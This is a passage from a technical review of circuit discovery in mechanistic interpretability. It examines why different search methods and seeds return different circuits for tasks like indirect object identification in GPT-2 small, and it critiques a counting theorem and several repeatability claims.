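But splitting the task also makes it much easier. All 15 of their templates introduce the names with "and", as in "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to". The answer is always the name after "and" in BABA prompts and the name before it in ABBA prompts. A circuit trained on BABA alone could learn to copy the name after "and" without checking which name appears twice. It would score 100% on BABA, 0% on ABBA and 50% on an equal mix of the two.

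Counting names, by contrast, works for both ABBA and BABA prompts. This could explain why DiscoGP keeps the core when it trains on the mixture but can do without it when it trains on either half. The ABBA and BABA circuits would then show that the model can solve two simpler tasks in other ways, and the mixed task might still need the core. Running the BABA circuit on ABBA prompts would be a quick test, since a circuit that identifies the repeated name should do well on both.

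*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the inputs within a task and found that the resulting differences in structure didn't correspond to differences in function. So we can't tell from separate ABBA and BABA circuits alone whether GPT-2 small itself handles the two orders differently.

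Nobody has shown a sparse DiscoGP circuit that works on the mixed task without the core. The claim that "no edge is indispensable" holds for single edges in the full model and for circuits that only have to handle one name order.

The split experiment also indicates that the core can do little inside the model. The ABBA and BABA circuits exclude the three core edges, so their complements contain all three, along with more than 96% of the graph. These complements score only 49.2% for ABBA and 48.0% for BABA, though they should do well if the core worked there as it does in isolation.

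## Why many circuits can pass the same test

A model can contain many circuits that pass the same test, and a search doesn't have to be noisy to find them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every candidate circuit in a tiny network and found 85 that did the network's task without error. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why language models should also contain many such circuits. They argue that a model has far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, so some circuits must produce nearly the same output. But this shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and it is an assumption that they also agree with the full model.

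### Checking every circuit in a small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. If a measurement $y$ depends on an input $x$ through $y=(a+b)x$, accurate data will determine the sum $a+b$, but no amount of data will determine $a$ and $b$ separately. Méloux and colleagues ask whether circuits are identifiable, given the tests that researchers use to accept them.

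Méloux and colleagues trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR has only four input combinations, so they could test a circuit on all of them, and the networks were small enough to list every circuit. They found 85 zero-error circuits in one XOR network and 59 in another. The search involved no mask training and no random seed, so an optimiser can't have caused the variety.

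An invented network shows how such numbers arise. One hidden neuron outputs 1 if at least one input is true (OR), and another outputs 1 if both are true (AND). The network subtracts the second from the first and answers "true" if the result is above 0.5, which gives XOR. Now suppose that the network has several copies of each neuron. A circuit still computes XOR if it keeps at least one OR neuron and at least as many AND neurons as OR neurons:

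| Copies of each neuron | Possible circuits | Circuits that compute XOR | Those with only two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 34 | 9 |
| 4 | 256 | 147 | 16 |

With two copies, the network already has two working circuits that share no neurons. But most of the 147 circuits in the last row are larger versions of a two-neuron circuit, and all of them compute XOR by the same method. A network with 85 circuits therefore may not have 85 mechanisms, or even two.

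Méloux and colleagues still found multiple explanations when they made the network larger, trained it for longer, added noise or trained it on several tasks at once. They also found 3,209 circuits in just the last layers of a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines the causes more closely, also using small perceptrons and Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, as in the invented network. Methods that make a network sparser, such as penalizing the size of its weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Simpler tasks reduced the number of causal pathways to one but increased the number of redundant circuits.

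For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation consists of a circuit and the algorithm it carries out, which for these networks is a set of logic gates. To find the algorithm, a researcher has to decide which activations of a neuron count as true. If a neuron has an activation of 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many inputs are true, it works as an OR gate when any nonzero activation counts as true, and as an AND gate when only 2 does. Each circuit can have many such interpretations, and Méloux and colleagues report median numbers from 38 to 910,000. These numbers are not comparable with the 85 and 59 circuits.

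They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that might implement it. To test a match, they replaced an internal value with the one from another input and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter than checking only the final answers, but several incompatible explanations still passed it.

### What to do about it

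Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several different tests. They could also stop expecting a unique explanation, which may not be necessary for predicting or controlling a model, although uniqueness matters if the aim is to understand the model. Finally, they could accept that interpretability may resemble other sciences in which several valid theories coexist.

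The second response is easiest to defend for a narrow purpose. To stop a model from completing IOI prompts, a researcher only needs a set of edges whose removal has that effect, even if another set would work equally well. But a researcher who claims that GPT-2 small completes these prompts through a particular mechanism has to show that other mechanisms don't explain the behavior equally well.

Whether stricter criteria are needed depends partly on whether the circuits that pass today's tests differ in ways that matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits that did the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also assumes that circuits needn't be unique, but reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Circuits with the same test score could fit either result, so researchers have to compare how their particular circuits function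 to find out which applies.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can list every subset of a small group of neurons, though not every circuit in a language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) listed all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 MLP neurons studied, in four models with roughly 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

In the main experiment, three of the models answered two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to France's capital, Paris. Yavuz copied activations from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is France, into the two-step question. Copying all 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each had the same effect when copied alone.

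This extends the toy result to models trained on ordinary text, though not to whole circuits. Every other neuron kept its normal value, so the subsets only had to change the model's answer, not produce one by themselves. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing the scores of two answers and didn't check what text each subset would make the model write.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how different sets of neurons can pass a loose test. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the correct city's lead by 27%. On 8 of 10 questions, separate subsets of these neurons each produced at least half the effect of zeroing all 12. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal, with no sign of information about the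 particular country or city.

The same effect could occur in DiscoGP, which also sets removed edges to zero. If runs with different seeds keep different edges to supply a constant signal, some of the variation between runs is unrelated to the content of the prompts. Repeating the runs with average values in place of zeros would show how much of the variation remains.

### Treating a circuit as a sum

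To extend the argument to whole circuits, Chen and colleagues treat the effect of a circuit as the sum of the effects of its edges. Each edge $e$ has a vector $\mathbf{s}_e$, which lists how much the edge changes every output that the test considers. If the test has $N$ prompts and considers $m$ logits for each, the vector has $D=Nm$ coordinates. The effect of circuit $C$ is then approximately

$$\mathbf{S}(C)=\sum_{e\in C}\mathbf{s}_e.$$

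Here is an invented model with four edges. The numbers are the amounts that each edge adds to Mary's lead over John on two IOI prompts whose correct answer is Mary:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 4 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| $d$ | 2 | 1 |

The model has six circuits with two edges. On prompt 1, their sums can only be 3, 4 or 5, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two circuits must have the same sum. For example, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ both add 4, although they share no edges. On prompt 2 they add 5 and 3, so a test that includes both prompts can distinguish them. No two of the six circuits have the same sums on both prompts.

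For the general case, suppose that no edge changes any output by more than $B$, and round every sum to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. With $s$ edges, each sum lies between $-sB$ and $sB$, which leaves at most about $2sB/\delta+1$ rounded values per coordinate. If the model has $E$ edges in total, two circuits must have the same rounded sums whenever

$$\binom{E}{s}>\left(\frac{2sB}{\delta}+1\right)^{D}.$$

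The left side is the number of circuits with $s$ edges, and the right side is the number of distinguishable results. Two circuits with the same rounded sums differ by at most $\delta$ in every coordinate.

### The margin and the overlap

Small differences in the logits don't matter if they leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the correct answer's logit leads every other logit by a margin $\gamma$. Changing each logit by less than $\gamma/2$ can't alter which one is highest. With a margin of 3, for example, the correct logit could fall by 1.4 and its rival could rise by 1.4, and the correct one would still be ahead by 0.2. Treating a circuit as a sum also introduces some error, at most $\eta$ per logit, so Chen and colleagues require

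$$\delta+\eta<\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

The margin has to hold on every prompt. If the model scores the right answer only slightly above the alternatives on one prompt, $\gamma$ is tiny for the whole test, and the circuits have to match very closely on all prompts.

Yavuz's results might seem to contradict this, because separate subsets were more common when the margin was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. The difference is that Yavuz's subsets pass by changing the answer, which is easier when the margin is small, while a circuit in the theorem passes by preserving it. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and describes the pattern as exploratory.)

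The pigeonhole principle also doesn't guarantee that the matching circuits are very different. On prompt 1 in the example, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$ both add 5, but they share edge $a$. In a large model, two matching circuits might differ by a single edge.

Chen and colleagues therefore add another condition. Let $K$ be the number of distinguishable results, and let $V$ be the number of circuits whose overlap with a given circuit exceeds a chosen IoU. The average number of circuits per result has to satisfy

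$$\frac{1}{K}\binom{E}{s}>1+V.$$

At least one result is then shared by so many circuits that they can't all overlap heavily with any one of them. Two of those circuits must therefore have an IoU at or below the chosen limit.

### How many outputs the count allows

Chen and colleagues don't put numbers into these conditions. The next table does so for GPT-2 small with $B=\delta$, meaning that a single edge can change an output by at most the amount that the test can distinguish. It gives the largest number of coordinates $D$ for which each condition holds:

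| Parts to choose from | Parts in the circuit | Any two circuits match | Two match with an IoU of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 components | 20 | 15 | not even 1 |
| 32,491 edges | 1,000 | 586 | 26 |

The first row follows the proof as Chen and colleagues wrote it. They count one "edge" for the output of each attention head and MLP, so GPT-2 small has $12\times13=156$ edges. In their experiments, they instead masked the connections between components.

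Counting the possible circuits among 156 components can't explain why circuits with little overlap pass the same test. Two random sets of 20 components have an IoU above 0.1 about 24% of the time, so the condition for the counting argument fails if the test can distinguish more than four results. A single coordinate already has 41 possible results. The repelled IOI circuits from DiscoGP overlap more because they use around 70% of the nodes. Two circuits that each use 109 of 156 components must share at least 62, which gives an IoU of at least about 40%.

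GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and about $10^{1937}$ possible circuits of 1,000 edges, enough to guarantee a match on up to 586 coordinates. That means up to 586 prompts if only the difference between the two names' logits counts. A match between circuits with an IoU of at most 0.1 is guaranteed on only 26 prompts, far fewer than the 200 that Bhaskar and colleagues used to train Edge Pruning or the 1,280 in each of Yu and colleagues' evaluations.

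This drop occurs because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which all the circuits with a given result are variations on one circuit, even though most random pairs of 1,000-edge circuits have an IoU of only about 1.5%. About one circuit in $10^{87}$ overlaps a given circuit by more than the limit. We can rule out the worst case only if the test has fewer than about $10^{87}$ possible results, and a test with 27 coordinates already has more.

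Each additional coordinate multiplies the number of distinguishable results by 2,001 while the number of circuits stays the same, so adding outputs to a test leaves fewer guaranteed matches. The choice of $B=\delta$ matters much less. If an edge could change an output by $10\delta$, the limits would fall from 586 to 450 and from 26 to 20.

Matching the whole vocabulary adds 50,257 coordinates per prompt, so even one prompt far exceeds both limits. This fits the finding that Edge Pruning circuits are more similar when trained with KL divergence than with a loss on two names, although the losses also differ in other ways.

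Exceeding a limit doesn't make circuits unique either. The bound allows for all 1,000 edges pushing an output in the same direction by the largest possible amount. Real edges partly cancel, so their sums usually fall in a narrower range and match more often. Two exact duplicates would match no matter how many prompts were used.

The prompts may also not be fully independent. If prompt 2 in the example were the same sentence as prompt 1 with "drink" changed to "snack", each edge would probably have almost the same effect on both, so adding prompt 2 to the test would distinguish between few circuits. IOI prompts come from a few templates, so hundreds of them may provide only a few dozen independent coordinates. Measuring the edge vectors on many prompts would show how many directions they vary in. This could greatly strengthen Chen and colleagues' argument, but they don't report such a measurement.

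### Whether the effects add up

The sum is more accurate for small changes than for a sparse circuit. Chen and colleagues assume that the model responds linearly as edges are removed and that each MLP keeps the same activation pattern. But a sparse circuit leaves out nearly every edge, so later components receive very different inputs and may respond differently. GPT-2's MLPs also use a smoothly curved activation function, so they wouldn't be exactly linear even with a fixed pattern.

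The proof also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the signal entering each component. In the real model, the effect of one edge therefore depends on the size of the total signal, which changes when other edges are removed.

Yavuz measured how well the effects of single neurons add up when at most 12 neurons change and the rest of the model stays in place. In the two-step questions, a rescaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets of neurons, depending on the model. The subsets had only about 80% of the effect that simple addition predicts. For the capital questions, addition was almost exact. These results support the approximation for small changes, but testing a sparse circuit changes nearly all of the model.

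One could test directly whether the theorem applies to the circuits that Chen and colleagues already have. This would mean estimating each edge's effect in the full model, adding up the effects of the edges in a DiscoGP circuit, and comparing that prediction with the logits from running the circuit. If the errors were often larger than half the margin, the theorem wouldn't apply to those circuits, however many circuits the count allowed.

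### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the model

Even if edge effects did add up perfectly, two circuits could agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose that in the four-edge example John leads Mary by 5 on prompt 1 when no edges are present. All four edges together shift the difference by 8 toward Mary, so Mary leads by 3 in the full model. Circuits $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ each shift it by only 4, so John still leads by 1 in both.

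The proof doesn't rule this out. Chen and colleagues first show that the logits of two matching circuits differ by at most $\delta+2\eta$, which follows from the count. They then state that each circuit is within $\delta+\eta$ of the full model:

$$\|\mathbf{z}^{C_i}(x)-\mathbf{z}(x)\|_\infty\le\delta+\eta.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}(x)$ contains the full model's logits on prompt $x$, $\mathbf{z}^{C_i}(x)$ contains those of circuit $C_i$, and the bars denote the largest difference in any logit. This inequality doesn't follow from the match between the circuits. In their formula, a circuit's logits are the full model's logits plus the circuit's sum. The inequality would therefore require each sum to be close to zero, but the count only shows that two sums are close to each other.

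The inequality has to come from an earlier assumption that the logits of "any circuit-pruned execution" stay within $\delta$ of the full model's. Read literally, that phrase includes a circuit with no edges. Every circuit would then give the model's answers, and counting would be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues may have meant only the two circuits in the theorem, but then the theorem assumes that both are faithful instead of proving it.

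The theorem also assumes that there are two edge sets with little overlap and nearly equal sums. The counting conditions are meant to justify this assumption, but they apply only within the limits above. Chen and colleagues prove only that if two such edge sets exist, and the logits of both circuits stay close enough to the full model's, then both circuits give the same answers as the model.

Their formula for the sum needs a correction as well. It starts from the full model, which already has every edge, and then adds the effects of the edges that the circuit keeps. Applied to the full model itself, this would count every edge twice unless all the effects happened to cancel. Subtracting the effects of the removed edges avoids the problem:

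$$\mathbf{z}^{C}(x)\approx\mathbf{z}(x)-\sum_{e\notin C}\mathbf{J}_e(x),$$

where $\mathbf{J}_e(x)$ is the effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$. The comparison between two circuits stays the same, so the count is unaffected. But the corrected formula makes it clearer what a faithful circuit needs. For a 1,000-edge circuit to stay close to the model, the combined effect of roughly 31,500 removed edges must be close to zero on every output in the test.

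Circuits that match each other but can't do IOI are easy to find. The output of GPT-2 small reads from 157 edges, and about 0.7% of all 1,000-edge circuits include none of them. With zero ablation, no signal from the prompt reaches the output in these circuits, so they all produce identical logits on every prompt, across the entire vocabulary. Two picked at random usually have an IoU below 2%. These circuits therefore satisfy the matching and low-overlap conditions without any assumption about linearity.

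The pigeonhole principle guarantees that many circuits get the same test result, but not that this result is a pass. A random selection of 1,000 edges probably fails at IOI, so the most common results are likely to belong to failing circuits. Proving that many circuits pass the same test would require a lower bound on the number of circuits whose outputs are close to the full model's, and a limit on how much those circuits overlap.

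Chen and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence than their theorem that GPT-2 small has several accurate IOI circuits with little overlap. Repelled DiscoGP runs found such circuits directly, and anyone can check their accuracy without assuming that edge effects add up. The theorem's count plausibly explains why a narrow test accepts more circuits than a broad one, but we can't use it to determine how many accurate circuits GPT-2 small has or how often a search will find a different one.

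## Methods that return nearly the same circuit every time

Some methods return almost the same circuit whatever the seed. In *Circuit Compositions*, five circuits from different seeds had an IoU of 1.0, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for most pairs of Edge Pruning circuits. But a method with little randomness can choose the same circuit every time and miss another that works just as well, so this agreement doesn't show that the model has only one circuit for the task. The same caution applies to methods that mask nodes instead of edges, adapt the model to a smaller circuit, or combine the results of many runs.

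### A mask without noise

The model in *Circuit Compositions* is an encoder-decoder transformer with 58 million parameters that performs ten kinds of edits on strings of symbols. The five circuits are for one of these edits, prepend, which takes two strings and writes the second before the first. The mask covers individual neurons, which here means the numbers that each attention or MLP module outputs. The model has 30 such modules with 512 outputs each, so the mask has 15,360 entries.

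The search method is continuous sparsification. Each neuron has a trainable score $s$, which determines its mask value directly:

$$m=\sigma(\beta s).$$

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP add random noise to this step, but continuous sparsification doesn't. To avoid half-open entries, it raises $\beta$ after each pass through the data until it reaches a maximum of 100 to 300, depending on the task. This gradual change is called annealing. The table shows its effect on three neurons whose scores stay fixed:

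| $\beta$ | Mask value at $s=0.05$ | At $s=0.01$ | At $s=-0.01$ | Slope of the mask value at $s=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.009 |

At first, all three mask values are about 0.5. As $\beta$ rises, they move apart, so even a small difference between two scores leads to one neuron being kept and the other removed. The slope in the last column determines how strongly the loss can still move the score. By the end, this slope is close to zero for the neuron at 0.05, so its score is effectively fixed. After training, the circuit consists of every neuron with a positive score.

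In the prepend runs, every score started at 0, so all five runs began with the same mask. The seed changed the order of the training examples, and the paper mentions no other source of randomness. Each run also went through its 16,000 examples 500 times, so the effects of the order had many passes to average out. With the same start and no noise, we should expect the same neurons to get the highest scores.

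Prepend is also a favourable case because its circuit is the largest of the ten, with 39% of the neurons. Two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of about 24%, so the agreement is far above chance. But a circuit this large can more often include both of two interchangeable neurons instead of just one. The paper says that the other tasks were just as repeatable, but it gives the overlap only for prepend.

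The researchers ablated neurons by setting them either to zero or to their average value on the task. Under each kind of ablation, different seeds gave nearly the same circuit. But the two kinds gave notably different circuits for the same task, even in cases where the zero-ablation circuit matched the model well.

The penalty weight also affected the circuit. On the copy task, a weight of $10^{-5}$ kept 16.2% of the neurons and a weight of $10^{-6}$ kept 29.8%. The two circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.992 and 0.999, where 1 means that the circuit's output distribution is identical to the model's. Because the circuits differ in size, their IoU can't exceed 0.54, and changing only the seed would not have revealed this variation.

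### Five random starts on Llama-3.2-1B

Haider and colleagues tested their node masks with more randomness. They searched for an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B using five seeds, with different starting values for the mask parameters in each. Their masks also use hard concrete noise, as Edge Pruning does. They still describe the attention heads chosen, the sparsity of each layer and the accuracy as highly consistent, and conclude that the method recovers the same circuit each time.

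A chart in the paper marks the heads that survived in all five runs, but the text doesn't list them or give an IoU. It does describe one circuit in detail. This circuit keeps 58 of the model's 512 heads, all in seven of the 16 layers:

| Layer | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept (of 32) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

A consistent sparsity profile is weak evidence by itself that the runs found the same circuit, so the individual heads have to be compared too. Two circuits with these numbers of heads in each layer, but with the heads chosen at random within each layer, would share about 19 heads and have an IoU of about 20%.

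The paper compares how many neurons survive in each layer, but not which ones. The circuit above keeps 4,600 of the 8,192 hidden neurons in the first MLP, and two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 39%. The runs could therefore keep the same heads but many different neurons.

Haider and colleagues prefer interchange ablation partly because they think zero or mean ablation can lead the search to a new solution instead of the model's own. They compare this to the finding that random networks can contain subnetworks that perform a task without their weights being trained. The corrupted prompt in interchange ablation supplies misleading information, so in their view the search has to keep the components that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. This may make circuits more faithful, but it isn't enough to make them repeatable, since Edge Pruning also uses corrupted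 prompts and its circuits vary with the seed.

Their learning rate may matter more. It was 0.03, compared with 0.8 in the main Edge Pruning runs, so each batch had less effect. Masking heads instead of edges may also help. The published runs differ in both respects and in the model, so comparing them doesn't show how much either one contributes.

Consistency across seeds doesn't mean that different search methods find the same circuit. Haider and colleagues also compared methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. Their own circuit had 34 heads and 6 MLPs, while their run of Edge Pruning kept 82 heads and all 12 MLPs. The accuracies were similar, at 95.8% and 95.2%, but the difference in size limits the node IoU to at most 43%, even if the larger circuit contains the whole smaller one. The smaller circuit also had a higher KL divergence, 0.466 compared with 0.169.

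Their DiscoGP circuit for IOI had 59 heads and an accuracy of 93.1%. Based on the number of heads in each layer, it can share at most 24 heads with the 34-head circuit, for an IoU of at most 35%. A circuit's accuracy can therefore stay above 90% with quite different heads. However, the two circuits didn't pass the same test equally well, because DiscoGP uses zero ablation and its circuit had a much higher KL divergence.

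### Adapting the model to a smaller circuit

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model's weights as well as choosing edges, to make the model perform a task through as few edges as possible. It tests four tasks, including IOI and Docstring, on eight models with up to about four billion parameters, using three seeds for each combination of task and model. The three runs share a model and dataset, so the seeds presumably vary the starting state of the added weights and the order of the prompts.

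The graph is much coarser than Edge Pruning's. All heads in a layer share one input, with no separate channels for queries, keys and values, so GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges instead of 32,491. Two runs therefore have fewer ways to connect the same components differently.

Each round of the search first scores every remaining edge with a version of EAP-IG and removes the lowest-scoring 30%. Interchange ablation supplies the signals for removed edges. The program then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, so that the circuit's output distribution matches the original model's. Senthil Kumar chose this target because training on the correct answers could let the adapter relearn the task through the remaining edges.

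The program accepts the cut only if three conditions hold on validation data. The circuit and the adapted model with all edges open must both stay within five percentage points of the full model's accuracy. The adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, may rise by at most 5%. If any condition fails, the program restores the previous state and tries a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%. It returns the smallest circuit that meets the conditions.

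The first ranking is probably almost the same for every seed, because a new adapter of this kind normally has no effect until training begins. Later rankings can differ because each run has trained its adapter differently.

Small differences near the stopping point can still change the IoU a lot. Suppose two runs agree on every cut until a final 30% cut, which is accepted in one run and rejected in the other, which stops there. Their IoU is then only 70%, although containment is 100%.

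The condensed circuits had fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, and were 8.1 times smaller on average. The reduction depends on the adapter. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search with the weights fixed, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations. This makes it hard to claim that the search found the small circuit in the original model.

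For IOI, the condensed circuit can be compared with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand. It has 24 heads, and 17 of them are in that set, whereas a random choice of 24 heads in GPT-2 small would include about four. The adapter therefore seems to have kept much of the original mechanism. But a circuit found at the same accuracy without an adapter has 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26. Adapting the model made eight or more of the original heads unnecessary. This is useful for simplifying the model, but it makes the condensed circuit a misleading account of how GPT-2 small does IOI.

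The output comparisons leave the same question open. Senthil Kumar reports in the introduction a median KL divergence of 0.215 between the condensed circuits and the original models, but writes in the description of the metrics that the KL figures across all tasks and models use the adapted model as the reference. It is therefore unclear which model the 0.215 was measured against. In 10 of 11 settings in a separate test, the condensed circuit predicted the original model's errors better than an ordinary circuit with the same number of edges did. This is good evidence that the circuit behaves like the original model, but two models can make the same mistakes through different computations.

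The condensed circuit is therefore best understood as a circuit of the adapted model. It can suggest which heads matter most in the original model. To check directly whether the same edges also suffice there, one can run them with the adapter switched off.

### Voting over random deletions

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave the model unchanged and combine many searches. They delete a random part of the dataset, run an ordinary search on the rest, and repeat this many times. The method certifies a component as in the circuit if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold $\tau$, and as out if the share that exclude it is above $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

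The component can be a neuron or an edge, depending on the search method. For the image models ResNet and ViT, Anani and colleagues ranked neurons by measures such as activation and kept the top share. For GPT-2 small, they scored edges with EAP-IG on tasks including IOI and Greater-Than. None of these searches trains a mask, so a seed mainly affects the random deletions.

Averaging over many runs makes the result repeatable. Suppose the method does 1,000 runs with a threshold of 0.9. An edge that belongs in 95% of all possible runs would, in most experiments, appear in about 93.6% to 96.4% of the 1,000 runs, so its status would almost never change. Only edges whose true share is very close to 90% could be certified with one seed and not with another. Anani and colleagues describe their circuits as "highly structurally stable", as one would expect from this procedure.

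The certificate concerns changes to the dataset. It covers any combination of up to $r$ added, removed or replaced examples, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. The formula follows from a short argument. If someone replaces $r$ examples, the change has no effect on runs that delete all of them, which happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The vote share can therefore fall by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If it started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is at least $1.5-\tau$.

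A high deletion rate gives a stronger guarantee but leaves each run with less data. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the certificate covers five changes, and each run would use about 20 prompts from a dataset of 200. At a deletion rate of 0.99, the certificate would cover 59 changes, but each run would use only about two prompts.

According to Anani and colleagues' theorem, a certified component keeps exactly the same status after any such change. The argument above supports a slightly weaker claim, because a share above one half can still be below $\tau$. Suppose a search includes an edge whenever at least one of seven particular prompts survives, and each prompt has a 70% chance of deletion. The edge's share is 91.8%, so a threshold of 0.9 certifies it, and the formula gives $r=1$. Removing one of the seven prompts lowers the share to 88.2%, and the method abstains. The certificate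 does rule out a change from certified in to certified out, or the reverse.

It also doesn't cover a different search method, ablation or measure of importance. One could in principle apply the voting to learned masks, with a new mask seed as well as new deletions in every run. This would show how often each edge appears, which the published IoUs for Edge Pruning don't. But Haider and colleagues timed one Edge Pruning run at 2,756 seconds, so 1,000 runs would take about 32 days one after another.

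On language tasks, the certified circuits, which omit unstable edges through abstention, had up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones, with equal or higher accuracy. In those cases, many of the edges that changed with the data weren't needed for the task. This supports the view that some of the variation between circuits consists of surplus edges, at least for EAP-IG.

### Repeatability and uniqueness

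A small change to the earlier two-edge example shows how a method can be repeatable even when there are two good circuits. Suppose that edge 1 carries 1% more of the signal than edge 2, so either would do the task almost equally well. Continuous sparsification from an even start would give edge 1 a small lead, which annealing would widen until only edge 1 remained. A method that ranks edges, as Circuit Condensation does, would cut edge 2 first. In Certified Circuits, if edge 1 ranked higher on every prompt, it would win the vote in every run and the certificate would be as strong as possible. All three methods would then return edge 1 every time.

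The result changes if edge 1 is stronger on half of the prompts and edge 2 on the other half. Each edge might then get about half of the votes, and the certified circuit would include neither, although the task needs one of them. A pair of abstentions like this could mean that the two edges are interchangeable, or that neither matters much. To tell which, one would have to test whether the circuit works with either edge added back.

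The choice between nodes and edges affects repeatability in a different way. Take a model with two components, A and B, where the output can read from both and B can also read from A. One circuit sends the input to A and B separately and adds their results. Another sends it to A, then from A to B, and then to the output:

| Circuit | Edges |
|---|---|
| In parallel | input → A, A → output, input → B, B → output |
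| In series | input → A, A → B, B → output |

The two circuits share two of five edges, so their edge IoU is 40%, but their node IoU is 100%. In total, five sets of edges put both A and B on a path from the input to the output, and a node mask represents all of them with the same circuit. DiscoGP circuits likewise overlapped much more in their nodes than in their edges. When a node mask returns the same heads every time, the model may still have several ways of connecting them.

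Node masks don't always have fewer entries than edge masks, so size can't be the general reason they return nearly the same circuit every time. Haider and colleagues' node mask for GPT-2 small has 55,465 entries, more than the number of edges, because it includes individual neurons. Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons had the same effect on a model's answer, so neurons can be interchangeable too. A node mask therefore still leaves a choice between similar neurons, although it removes the choice of connections.

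The four experiments therefore differ in whether they could have found an alternative circuit:

| Experiment | What could lead to an alternative | What limits the search |
|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Compositions* | order of the examples | same starting mask and no noise |
| Haider and colleagues | starting values and noise | five runs, and no choice of connections |
| Senthil Kumar | differences in how the adapter trains | three runs, and a model that changes with the circuit |
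| Anani and colleagues | prompts that favour different components | returns abstentions, not a second circuit |

Haider and colleagues' experiment had the best chance of finding a different circuit, since both the start and the noise could push a run towards different heads. Their consistent results are some evidence that there is no other set of heads that the method finds easily. But they did only five runs. If each run had a one-in-five chance of leading to another circuit, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five did, and a 51% chance with three runs.

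Senthil Kumar also tested every subset of the edges in each of 19 small circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller circuit that still worked. This test can prove that a circuit has no unnecessary edges, but it can't find an alternative that uses edges outside the circuit.

A more direct test for alternative circuits is to search again while penalising the components already found, as Chen and colleagues did with DiscoGP. The prepend circuit in *Circuit Compositions* leaves 61% of the neurons unused, so a second search with a higher penalty on the other 39% could find an alternative that changing the order of the examples would never reveal.

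## One circuit or many: what the variation is evidence of

Searches probably return different circuits mainly because many edges in a model can replace one another. The circuits vary whether or not the search trains a mask. Researchers who tested the differing edges mostly found that they do the same job. This is evidence for one mechanism that many edge lists can describe, rather than several independent circuits. However, no one seems to have published such a test on Edge Pruning or DiscoGP circuits from different seeds.

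There are four possible explanations for the variation, and a different observation would count against each:

| Explanation | Why two runs differ | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit, measured with noise | The search makes errors | The circuits stay different, and equally faithful, as data and training increase |
| Many equally valid circuits | Each run finds one of several | One circuit stops working when the edges that only another circuit uses are removed |
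| One mechanism, many edge lists | Different edges carry the same signals | Signals can't be swapped between circuits, or the circuits respond differently to new prompts |
| Several mechanisms in one task | Runs favour different kinds of prompt | The circuits vary just as much when all prompts are of one kind |

More than one explanation can be true. A noisy search could, for example, be choosing among interchangeable edges.

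### The same variation without a trained mask

ACDC finds a circuit without training a mask or sampling noise. It starts from the whole graph and tries removing one edge at a time, working from the output back towards the input. If removing an edge raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold, ACDC removes it permanently. In the earlier example of two edges that carry the same signal, ACDC would remove whichever edge it visited first, because the other still supplies the signal, and would then have to keep the other.

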